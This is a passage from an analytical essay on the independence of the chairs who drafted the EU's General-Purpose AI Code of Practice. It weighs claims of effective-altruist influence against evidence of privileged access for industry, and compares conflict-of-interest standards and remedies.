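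The profile is mostly about copyright, which has its own department in the Commission, so officials may have intervened less in the safety chapter. But the profile's statement about prior coordination covers every draft. If a safety chair had tried to write a private agenda into the text, officials could have noticed it in any of the three drafts or the final version. They might have let it pass because they agreed with it or were short of time, but the chairs could not have hidden it from them.

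The European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that the Commission "received" the final version from 13 independent experts. That wording makes the experts sound like the sole authors, which is hard to reconcile with the university's account.

The Commission could also have written common rules itself if the AI Office had judged the Code inadequate. The chairs therefore had to write something officials would accept, or risk wasting ten months of unpaid work. The favourable assessment came only three weeks after publication, which suggests that the Commission had settled its main objections beforehand.

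Approval is weaker evidence about bias. The European Commission could judge a text an adequate tool for showing compliance even if it favoured some risks over others, because the law allows more than one reasonable list of risks.

### Who took part

Laura Caroli's article for CSIS is the best short account of the participants. She counted effective altruists or longtermists as one of three civil society groups. Industry made up roughly 20% of participants, or about 200 people if the total was around 1,000. That share included the open-source community and businesses that build on other companies' models, so the developers of the most advanced models were a smaller group.

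Caroli thought this imbalance endangered the Code. She wrote that civil society and independent experts "substantially outnumber industry", and that a process that worked against industry would leave the Code without legitimacy. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an undated lobbying paper about the second draft, went further and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society", although most of the chairs worked at universities.

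Headcounts matter less than these complaints imply, because participants did not vote. The headcounts also combine groups with different aims, since Caroli classes both a publishers' association and a longtermist think tank as civil society. She gives no figure for the longtermists, so her account shows that they were present but not whether they were overrepresented.

The safety organisations that took part are harder to identify. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, confirms in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that it participated. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative said that its meeting on risk tiers contributed to the Code. The initiative is the clearest case of an organisation with both a documented contribution and a grant from Open Philanthropy, although the grant came only in March 2025.

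Staff at three other AI policy groups followed the drafting closely enough to criticise it in public: Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society. It is unclear who paid for their work on the Code. Caroli named no organisations, so putting any of these groups in her longtermist category would be guesswork.

The Future of Life Institute was one of the donors to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. If the institute submitted comments on the drafts, a donor to Bengio's organisation was asking for changes to a text he was helping to write. Submitting comments would have been open and normal, and nothing suggests that the donation was connected to the Code. The feedback forms would show whether the institute asked for anything and whether the chairs agreed.

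### A careers guide on the Effective Altruism Forum

Some people in the movement did want influence over EU rules on AI. In February 2024, an anonymous author posted a guide to careers in EU AI policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The author called the new AI Office the largest opportunity for impact and urged readers to apply and encourage talented friends to do the same. The Office planned to hire about 100 people, roughly 80 of them from outside its parent department, and the author thought early recruits would have a lasting effect.

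The author also said the aim was for regulators to devote most of their resources to the largest risks and companies. The post said the Office would soon have to start on codes and a list of risks, so the author had correctly seen where important decisions would be made.

But one anonymous person wrote the post about seven months before the Commission named the chairs. It did not mention the role of chair, and there is no evidence that any chair read it or that anyone joined the AI Office because of it. Much of its advice would also have suited anyone who wanted to work on AI policy in Brussels. It suggested national regulators, standards bodies, companies in the chip industry and several Brussels think tanks, including CEPS, which had published an attack on longtermism the month before.

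Encouraging like-minded people to apply for public jobs is ordinary political behaviour, and human-rights groups and trade associations have the same reasons to do it. Critics will be more suspicious of the author's explanation for staying anonymous, which is that open discussion of these routes could damage their reputation. The post gives some support to the claim that people in the movement sought jobs in the AI Office, but very little to any claim about the chairs.

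### What the companies could do

There is much better evidence of privileged access for AI companies than for effective altruists. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their April 2025 report on interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous, and on confidential lobbying papers. They found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops.

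In the ordinary meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, so most could respond to a speaker only with emojis. Civil society got a workshop of its own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group ARTICLE 19 said organisers told participants at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

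The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced a meeting on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The chairs would lead the discussion, and companies could talk to them directly. The Commission promised then, and again in December, to send minutes to all participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the minutes never arrived.

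The Commission rejected the report's conclusion. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that nobody received any "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. The Commission could have made a stronger case by defending providers' greater access instead of denying it. Under Article 56, providers may "participate" in drawing up a code, while other groups may "support the process". Providers also have to carry out the duties and know most about their own models.

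Both organisations behind the report campaign against corporate lobbying, so they have a cause of their own. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that they also complained about the consultancies that supported the drafting. Two of the people they quote by name, Farrell and Uuk, work for groups that wanted strong safety duties. None of this undermines the facts that the Commission itself published.

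The report's most important finding is that Google and Microsoft sent lobbying papers to member states arguing, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. The chairs moved it off the mandatory list in the third draft. This is the only known case of a documented request from identifiable participants matching the most disputed change to the text. No comparable request from an effective-altruist or AI safety organisation has come to light.

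The match does not prove that the companies caused the change. The companies sent their papers to governments, and there is no record of how the argument reached the chairs, if it did. The chairs gave a legal reason they could have reached on their own. In the same draft, they also strengthened the duty to get an outside assessment, which the companies had argued against. But a critic who infers influence from a grant to a chair's employer has stronger evidence here, because the chairs made a change that the companies wanted.

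Companies had privileged access in the final weeks too. MLex reported that bilateral talks were held to secure the leading companies' support, although the companies had still not seen the copyright rules. Oueslati and the former Commission official Paul Nemitz complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Tech Policy Press) that a few US companies had exclusive access to the latest text. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* that providers would see the final version on 2 July, a day before the closing plenary. Yet the companies did not get everything they wanted, since the final text was stronger on fundamental rights than the third draft.

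### Meetings, feedback forms and confidentiality

Peukert kept a public diary of his meetings because he was concerned about undue influence. Goethe University's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* names at least eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as music publishers, academic publishers and a news agency. He discussed the final version of the code with the German, Italian and Finnish governments in late June 2025, before it was public. The list includes no AI safety organisations, which is unsurprising because he worked on copyright.

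No similar diary by a safety chair has turned up. The safety chairs probably had bilateral meetings too, since the AI Office encouraged them. It would be useful to know how many were with companies, rights groups and safety organisations, though even a complete diary would show only who had a chance to persuade the chairs.

The written feedback could show more. The Commission holds about 150 feedback forms on Working Group 2's part of the second draft and about 107 on the same part of the third. In December 2025, a researcher requested these forms and the workshop minutes. The Commission first tried to limit the request to 15 documents, and later sent several batches of files.

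Someone with the full set could look for a change that only safety groups requested and that the chairs then made. The phrase "non-human welfare", which first appeared in the second draft, would be a good place to start. If companies, governments or rights groups had requested the same change, the safety groups' request would be much weaker evidence. Even a match would not show why the chairs accepted the idea, since they may have found the argument convincing.

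The chairs signed declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. This makes it hard for them to explain their decisions, so their silence about who asked for what is not evidence that they have something to hide.

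## How independence was judged, for the chairs and in comparable cases

The AI Office published its test of independence in July 2024, two months before it named the chairs. The test was strict as written, but almost nothing is public about how officials applied it. The AI Office also never defined independence, so whether a chair at an institute funded by Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest depends on which meaning of the word is used.

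### The test for the chairs

The European AI Office wrote in its call for candidates that a chair "must have no financial interest or other interest" that could affect their independence, impartiality or objectivity. Applicants had to send a CV and declare any direct or indirect interests related to the drafting. The call did not define "other" or "indirect" interests. Read literally, these terms could include a grant to a candidate's employer from a foundation with strong views about AI risk.

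Later descriptions of the test were shorter. The Commission's announcement of the chairs, which Sharing4Good reproduces, mentions expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. In the first draft, which the Commission published in November 2024, the chairs wrote that the selection was for "expertise, experience, independence". In the third draft, they expanded "independence" to "independence (including absence of financial interests)".

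The added words mention only money, so they are narrower than the call. They are weak evidence that the test had changed, because the chairs signed that statement more than five months after the AI Office selected them, and "including" allows for other interests.

None of these documents shows whether the AI Office considered non-profit funding. Past employment cannot have disqualified anyone automatically, because the Commission's own biographies mention Alexander Zacherl's work at DeepMind and Markus Anderljung's at GovAI. According to the call, the AI Office "might" publish the declarations and CVs of the people it appointed, but no declaration by any of the thirteen has been found. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a chair declared an employer's grants, or how officials assessed them. The AI Office showed participants slides about the applications and the selection, which may contain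 part of the answer. The researcher who requested the feedback forms also asked for a copy of the slides.

Candidates declared their interests by 25 August 2024, and the call mentions no duty to update the declaration. Donations to Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and the Oxford grant of March 2025 became public months later.

The European Commission (2025) closed this gap when it recruited the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. Candidates had to show independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models when they applied and throughout their term. This rule applies for longer than the one for the chairs but is narrower, since it would exclude a Google employee but admit a GovAI employee.

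Officials had good reason to think mainly about independence from companies. Writing for Euronews before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer recalled the EU's 2018 code on disinformation, in which many auditors thought the companies had promised only the minimum. The Commission then pressed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair, and the AI Office used that experience as a model. The arrangement was meant to limit companies' influence, not to address a chair whose salary came partly from a philanthropist.

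### Questions from the European Parliament

MEPs Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak questioned the selection in September 2024. Kroet reported that they also wanted to know how the chairs could produce an adequate Code in so little time. *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* (Bertuzzi, 2024) added that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. The Commission named the thirteen six days after that article appeared, without having answered the MEPs.

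Parltrack's *Written questions of Svenja HAHN*, a page in an independent database of parliamentary records, dates a question about the appointment of the chairs to 5 December 2024, after the chairs had published their first draft. This could be the September question entered late, or a second one. No Commission answer to either question has been found. In a formal answer, the Commission could have explained how officials judged independence.

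The questions look like ordinary scrutiny of public appointments. Earlier that year, the same three MEPs had argued in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024) that the head of the new AI Office should be an international expert with a proven record. Neither that question nor the press reports of the later one mention effective altruism.

### Money, employers and opinions

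People who dispute the chairs' independence may be applying any of three standards. The financial standard is whether a person stands to gain or lose money from the decision. The institutional standard is broader and concerns whether they have a tie to an organisation with a stake in the decision or a known position on it. The intellectual standard is whether they had already made up their mind on the question before taking the post.

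Philanthropic funding is hard to classify as a financial interest. A foundation that pays for an institute's general costs does not usually earn anything from a particular clause in the Code, which suggests that the institute's staff have no financial interest in it. But if the foundation cares how the clause turns out, and staff expect it to renew the grant only if it is pleased with the result, they do have money at stake. The AI Office could have settled this by defining "indirect interest".

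#### The argument in medicine

Medical researchers have also argued for years about the independence of the specialist panels that write treatment guidelines for doctors. Some panel members have taken money from drug companies, and many more have built careers on a particular treatment.

Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy, who study bias in health research, argued in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that only some interests belong under conflict-of-interest rules. A person can decline or end a financial relationship, but everyone has beliefs, training and experience that they can't give up to serve on a committee. Bero and Grundy worried that treating opinions as conflicts would distract from financial conflicts and could exclude people because of who they are or what they have said. They preferred to address the influence of beliefs in other ways, such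 as being open about them and including a variety of people.

Research on drug trials gives them some support. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. Prior opinions are much harder to measure, so there is less evidence about how much they bias a panel. This lack of evidence is a reason for caution about strict rules, but it doesn't show that opinions do no harm.

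Gordon Guyatt and colleagues took the opposite view in *The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (2010). The new rules they described, for an American guideline on preventing and treating blood clots, gave intellectual conflicts the same weight as financial ones. A specialist could have an intellectual conflict from publishing a study that bore directly on a recommendation, or from holding a research grant on the subject, even one from a government or charity. Conflicted specialists could still explain the evidence but were not supposed to decide the recommendation. Experts in research methods, with no important conflicts, led the guideline's chapters.

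In *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (2018), Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth also defended the wider definition. They argued that beliefs and loyalties can distort judgement and cause harm, and that the difficulty of managing them does not justify ignoring them.

If Guyatt's rules had applied to the Code, they would have affected both traditions of AI research. Someone who had published on loss of control would have had to leave the decision about that risk to others, as would someone who had published on algorithmic bias when discrimination came up. Marta Ziosi wrote her doctorate on algorithmic bias.

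The medical comparison is also limited because a guideline panel can often check a specialist's opinion against clinical trials, but nobody can run a trial on the probability that people lose control of an advanced model. The drafters' prior judgement therefore matters more in the Code than in most guidelines, which is more reason to worry about it. But a neutral leader is also harder to find for the Code. An expert in methods can lead a medical panel because there are agreed methods for reading trials, and the Code's drafters have few agreed methods to rely on.

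### The consultancies

The AI Office hired three organisations to support the drafting: Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian consultancy in the Accenture group; and CEPS, the think tank that had attacked longtermism. As the drafting neared its end in 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint about the two consultancies for the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

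Kroet reported the main allegation against Wavestone, which was that it had announced in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to introduce the AI assistant Copilot in French companies, and had won a Microsoft partner award the following year. The main allegation she reported against Accenture was that it earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services. The Commission's tender had ruled out "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance", and the campaign groups argued that the Commission should have rejected bidders with a commercial stake.

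How much this matters depends on what the consultancies did. The European AI Office had described their work as logistical and administrative, but one example it gave was "consolidating inputs". Someone who condenses several hundred submissions into a summary can affect which comments the chairs notice. There is no public evidence that either firm used this position to help a client.

Earlier cases suggest that the complaint was serious. The Commission once hired the asset manager BlackRock to study how bank supervision should take account of environmental and social factors. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case* reports that then Ombudsman Emily O'Reilly criticised the Commission's checks for conflicts of interest before it awarded the contract. The European Ombudsman (2023) later dealt with a study of EU merger policy that the Commission had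 given to a consultancy specialising in competition law. The Commission cancelled that contract during the inquiry because people might see the result as biased, without waiting for proof that it was.

No decision on the complaint about Wavestone and Intellera has been found. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three open inquiries into AI. None concerns the consultancies, but one concerns possible gaps between the AI Act and a related code of practice, including on reporting energy use. The Ombudsman may have declined the complaint or closed it with little publicity.

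### The Siemens chairman

The same issue arose in June 2026 over a more prominent appointment, that of Siemens chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe as the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI. His role was to advise on how European industry could adopt AI faster. In *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the post was unpaid and would last until 31 March 2027. Snabe agreed to suspend his seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and C3.ai, a business software company. He kept his position at Siemens, which the Commission did not regard as a conflict of interest.

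Forty-one centre-left MEPs asked the Commission to publish Snabe's declaration of interests and its full assessment, and to explain when he would have to step aside. Haeck (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, notes that the appointment came weeks after Siemens had helped to secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*, describes a complaint by Transparency International EU and three other campaign groups. The groups also objected to Snabe's seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment for data centres, and of the investment fund Temasek.

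The Commission answered that it had taken precautions. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) mentions the suspended seats and measures for the period after Snabe leaves the post. However, Borak's *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (2026) reports that in August the Commission said it could not release documents from its assessment of the conflict because of privacy concerns.

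The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). No outcome has turned up. The case title, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (European Ombudsman, 2026), refers to the EU's staff rules and its rules on special advisers. The call for chairs of the Code cites neither set of rules.

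The Ombudsman has judged such appointments before. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Commission failed to adequately examine adviser's conflicts of interest, Ombudsman rules* (2011) quotes a finding that the Commission must have the necessary information about a prospective adviser's private interests before it concludes that there is no conflict. If it lacks that information, it has to get it. This modest requirement works under any definition of independence. The AI Office partly met it by asking would-be chairs for declarations. There is no record of whether anyone checked the declarations or asked who funded a candidate's employer.

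### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies the three standards to these cases. The chair in the first row is a typical employee of a grant-funded institute who has no personal grant or shares in an AI company.

| Case | Financial standard | Institutional standard | Intellectual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair employed by a grant-funded institute | Passes, unless the employer's grants count as an indirect interest | Fails if the funder has a known position | Depends on what the chair has written and campaigned for |
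| Wavestone and Intellera | Fail, if the facts in the complaint are right | Fail | No known position on the list of risks |
| Snabe | Fails on the critics' account; the Commission disagrees | Fails | Favours wider use of AI, as the post requires |

The financial standard separates the chair from the other two cases, and it is the closest to the chairs' own wording in March 2025. The rules can affect how much a company that sells AI services earns, but GovAI's income does not obviously depend on whether discrimination is on the mandatory risk list. Someone can therefore object to Snabe because of Siemens and accept the chair without contradiction.

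Everybody in the table fails the institutional standard, and many people outside it would too. Bengio, for example, would fail because of gifts to Mila from both Google and Open Philanthropy. A standard this broad could still help decide what people must declare, but using it to choose drafters would mostly select people whom no funder or employer had ever supported in work on advanced AI.

Judging independence by intellectual commitments instead of financial ties changes who looks most suspect. The consultancies have the clearest commercial ties, but they would draw less suspicion because they have no known opinion on the disputed risks. Daniel Privitera would face questions about his institute's lobbying rather than its donors. Longtermists would also question CEPS over its publications, although a think tank's publications often express the views of individual staff members.

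How strictly to judge independence also depends on the job. Governments often hire advisers for their opinions, and the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier defended Snabe by saying he was there for "the other side", meaning innovation rather than regulation. Other advisers can contradict him, and officials can ignore him. A settled opinion is harder to reconcile with the chairs' task of combining other people's comments, so it is reasonable to apply the intellectual standard more strictly to them than to Snabe.

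### Remedies and their costs

The AI Office will have to make similar judgements again. In its *Call for participants* (2026), it asked experts what independence it should demand of the outside evaluators who test models under the Code. Many suitable evaluators work in the same small field as the safety chairs. The technical standards that should eventually replace the Code raise related concerns, which the European Ombudsman has taken up in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

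#### Published declarations

The AI Office already had the chairs' declarations, so publishing them would have taken little effort. To be useful, the declarations would have needed to cover the main funders of the chairs' employers and to stay up to date, as the rule for the scientific panel implies.

Some good candidates might not want to publish their finances in return for ten months of unpaid work. Readers could also misuse the disclosures, because in a field with a few large funders, a list of ties would make many qualified people look compromised, including some whose views had nothing to do with the money. But the Snabe case shows that when the Commission keeps its assessment private, its assurance that there is no conflict persuades only people who already trusted it.

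#### A mix of outlooks

Bero and Grundy's approach suggests choosing drafters who disagree with one another, the only remedy here that directly addresses the charge of concentration.

In *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, Breton (2022) told Parliament that the Commission's earlier, broader expert group on AI ended with 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. Only members who applied in a personal capacity had to be free of potential conflicts of interest. The others could represent an interest openly, which is more honest than expecting everyone to have none. But 50 people cannot easily draft a detailed text in nine months.

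With nine posts to fill, officials would have to decide which outlook each candidate held while also balancing nationality and gender. Candidates may resent the label or start to act as delegates for a camp. The shortage of experts is less of an obstacle than it seems, however, because deciding which harms count as systemic is partly a legal question. A specialist in discrimination law or product safety could help answer it without knowing how to train a model. Working Group 1 had law professors among its chairs, but the three safety groups had none, judging by the positions listed in the Commission's announcement.

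#### Recusal

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest steps aside from a particular decision. It suits large bodies and narrow conflicts. But the safety chairs were a small group, and the disputed decision about which risks to make mandatory affected the whole chapter.

If the AI Office had applied the institutional standard to every tie that existed by June 2025, Bengio and Nitarshan Rajkumar would have had to step aside, leaving Privitera as the only chair of Working Group 3. If it had also applied the intellectual standard, Privitera's lobbying might have ruled him out too, leaving the group with no chair for that decision. A softer standard, like the one in Guyatt's guideline, would let conflicted chairs explain the evidence but leave the decision to others. This would require a few substitutes from outside the field, who would rely heavily on the conflicted experts' explanations.

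Recusal works better for a clear financial interest. A chair with shares in a provider could sell them or stay out of the decision, and nobody would need to examine the chair's beliefs.

#### Written reasons

The last option is to examine the chairs' decisions instead of the chairs themselves. For each contested change, the chairs would state what they changed, which arguments they considered and why they rejected the alternatives. They did some of this in the notes to the third draft, but did not explain why discrimination no longer met their own criterion for systemic risk. Critics would have learned more from two or three paragraphs on that point than from a complete list of grants.

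Giving written reasons excludes no one, so it suits fields where qualified people are scarce. It takes time, which the chairs lacked between the second and third drafts, but they could have given reasons for only the few changes that drew the most objections. People can also write respectable reasons for a choice they made on other grounds, and a reader may not be able to tell. But opponents can test a written reason, as CDT did with the chairs' claim about other laws.

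This would work only if the AI Office relaxed its confidentiality rules, which currently prevent the chairs from freely adding the missing explanations.
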